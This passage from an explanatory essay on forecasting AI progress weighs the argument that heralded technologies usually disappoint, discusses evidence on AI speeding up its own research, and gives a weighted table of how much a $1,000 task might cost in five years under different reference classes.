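The last row is probably too optimistic, because researchers also need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Even so, AI would be improving faster than nearly every technology in the cost records. The argument therefore supports continued improvement much more strongly than improvement at the present speed.

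### "Most heralded technologies disappoint, so AI will"

The opposite argument starts from the history of failed predictions:

1. Most technologies that people herald as transformative fall short of expectations.
2. AI is a heralded technology like the others.
3. So AI will probably fall short of expectations.

Whether the first premise is true depends on who heralded the technologies and how one counts. In the records that include failures, success rates ranged from about 7% for drugs entering human trials to 55% for planned American nuclear plants. Albright's judges accepted about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's predictions for 2000, but 80% of those about computers and communications. No comparable list of heralded technologies seems to exist. The premise is plausible for technologies in general but doubtful for information technology.

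The strongest reply to the second premise is that AI already has paying users, so it has passed the stage at which most technologies fail. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week and that AI spread faster than the personal computer had. Similarly, a drug that has reached its last large trial is far more likely to be approved than one entering its first.

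The strength of this reply depends on how many disappointing technologies also attract many users. Suppose that one heralded technology in five lives up to expectations, and that all of those reach hundreds of millions of users. If only one in twenty of the disappointments reaches that many, then a technology with that many users has an 83% chance of being one of the successes. If a quarter of the disappointments do, the chance is 50%.

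The best comparison also depends on what people expect of AI. AI will not vanish the way most abandoned technologies did, because people already use it to write code and translate documents. Whether it can do most office work is a separate question, with its own usefulness threshold. A technology can also stay in use for years without repaying its development costs. Concorde carried paying passengers for 27 years and never came close. AI's users would have to pay much more in total than they do now to support spending that grows three- or fourfold a year. If they don't, investors could cut back, and slower progress would then disappoint more customers.

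Changing benchmarks also weaken this argument. Researchers write new tests to be too hard for current systems, so at any given time AI does badly on some test. When researchers released FrontierMath in 2024, the best systems solved under 2% of its problems, but within about a year GPT-5 solved about 25%. To show that AI has disappointed, a critic needs a prediction with a fixed task and date. In Grace's surveys, researchers predicted when AI would reach specific milestones, and it reached many of them earlier than they expected.

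The argument is most convincing about timing. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems that match human diagnosis in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration into hospitals and training of doctors. Small and medium-sized firms, which employ 60% of the world's workers, often lack the expertise and computing equipment to adopt AI. Promises about how soon AI will change a whole industry are therefore more likely to disappoint than promises about its capabilities.

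### AI systems that help to develop AI

Both arguments compare AI with technologies that people improved. Engineers have used computers to design computer chips for decades, and machinists use machine tools to make better ones. Critics' objection to such comparisons, that no earlier technology helped to develop itself, is therefore not literally true. Even with computers' help, the cost of transistors fell at a fairly steady rate, which suggests that a technology can contribute to its own development without its progress accelerating, perhaps because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

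A narrower version of the objection is more persuasive. Chip-design software did calculations for engineers, who still decided what to build. AI systems can already write code and run experiments, and may eventually choose the experiments too. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each advance speeds up the next, decades of progress could happen in years.

The evidence from late 2026 is mixed on how much AI speeds up its own development. METR estimated a twofold speedup at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI's help with research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that Google DeepMind found no significant speedup in its own work, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab credited the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power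 and investment in its organization. But a month later, according to The News International, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The two findings could both be right, because a company can automate a lot of its work before the whole process gets much faster. If AI does a share s of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their usual pace,

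speedup = 1 / (1 − s)

Automating 20% of the work makes the process 1.25 times as fast, automating half doubles its speed, and automating 90% would make it ten times as fast. Writing code is only part of AI research, and experiments can take weeks to show whether an idea worked. A lab could therefore see small gains for years and then large ones quickly. So DeepMind's result is weak evidence about what will happen once AI does most of the research.

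If METR's central estimate is right and the faster pace lasts, the next five years will bring as much progress as ten years at the earlier pace. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, which would mean 6.5 to 15 years' worth of progress. Past technologies offer little help in choosing between these figures. DNA sequencing, the OECD's analogue for accelerating progress, has a cost curve of the right shape, but it sped up because companies invented new sequencing methods, which is a different cause from AI's.

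### Weighting several classes

No single reference class fits AI well, so a forecaster needs a way to use several. The table shows a forecast, based on illustrative weights, of what a task that costs $1,000 today would cost in five years.

| Reference class | Yearly fall in log price | Cost after five years | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that levelled off | 0 | $1,000 | 15% |
| Median of the 66 technologies with cost records | 0.06 | $741 | 5% |
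| Information technology (transistors) | 0.50 | $82 | 30% |
| AI's own record, Zhu | 0.73 | $26 | 25% |
| AI's own record, Roodman and Bye, two years after a score is first reached | 1.55 | $0.44 | 20% |
| AI's own record, Roodman and Bye, average | 2.56 | less than 1 cent | 5% |

The forecasts range from no change to a fall of more than 300,000-fold, so the choice of class matters far more than any refinement of the method within one class. With a range this wide, an average price is misleading. The weighted average is $218, mostly because of the 15% chance that the price doesn't fall at all, and no class predicts a price near that. Averaging the logarithms instead gives $21. Someone planning a budget would learn more from the separate outcomes. With these weights, the task has an 80% chance of becoming at least ten times cheaper and a 25% chance of becoming at least a thousand times cheaper.

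The weights should reflect how well each class would have predicted AI's record so far. The median technology gets only 5% because, of the 66 technologies in the collection, only DNA sequencing fell in cost faster than AI, even using Zhu's estimate for AI. But AI's recent progress isn't evidence against the class of technologies that levelled off, because airliners also improved quickly until they stopped. The weight on that class has to be based on something else, such as how often past technologies stalled, which gives about 18% over five years. The table uses slightly less because a price can keep falling after the best performance levels off.

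Doubling the weight on stalls to 30% and reducing the others in proportion would lower the chance of a tenfold fall from 80% to 66%, and of a thousandfold fall from 25% to 21%. Deciding whether Zhu, or Roodman and Bye, measured the right price would change the chance of a thousandfold fall much more.
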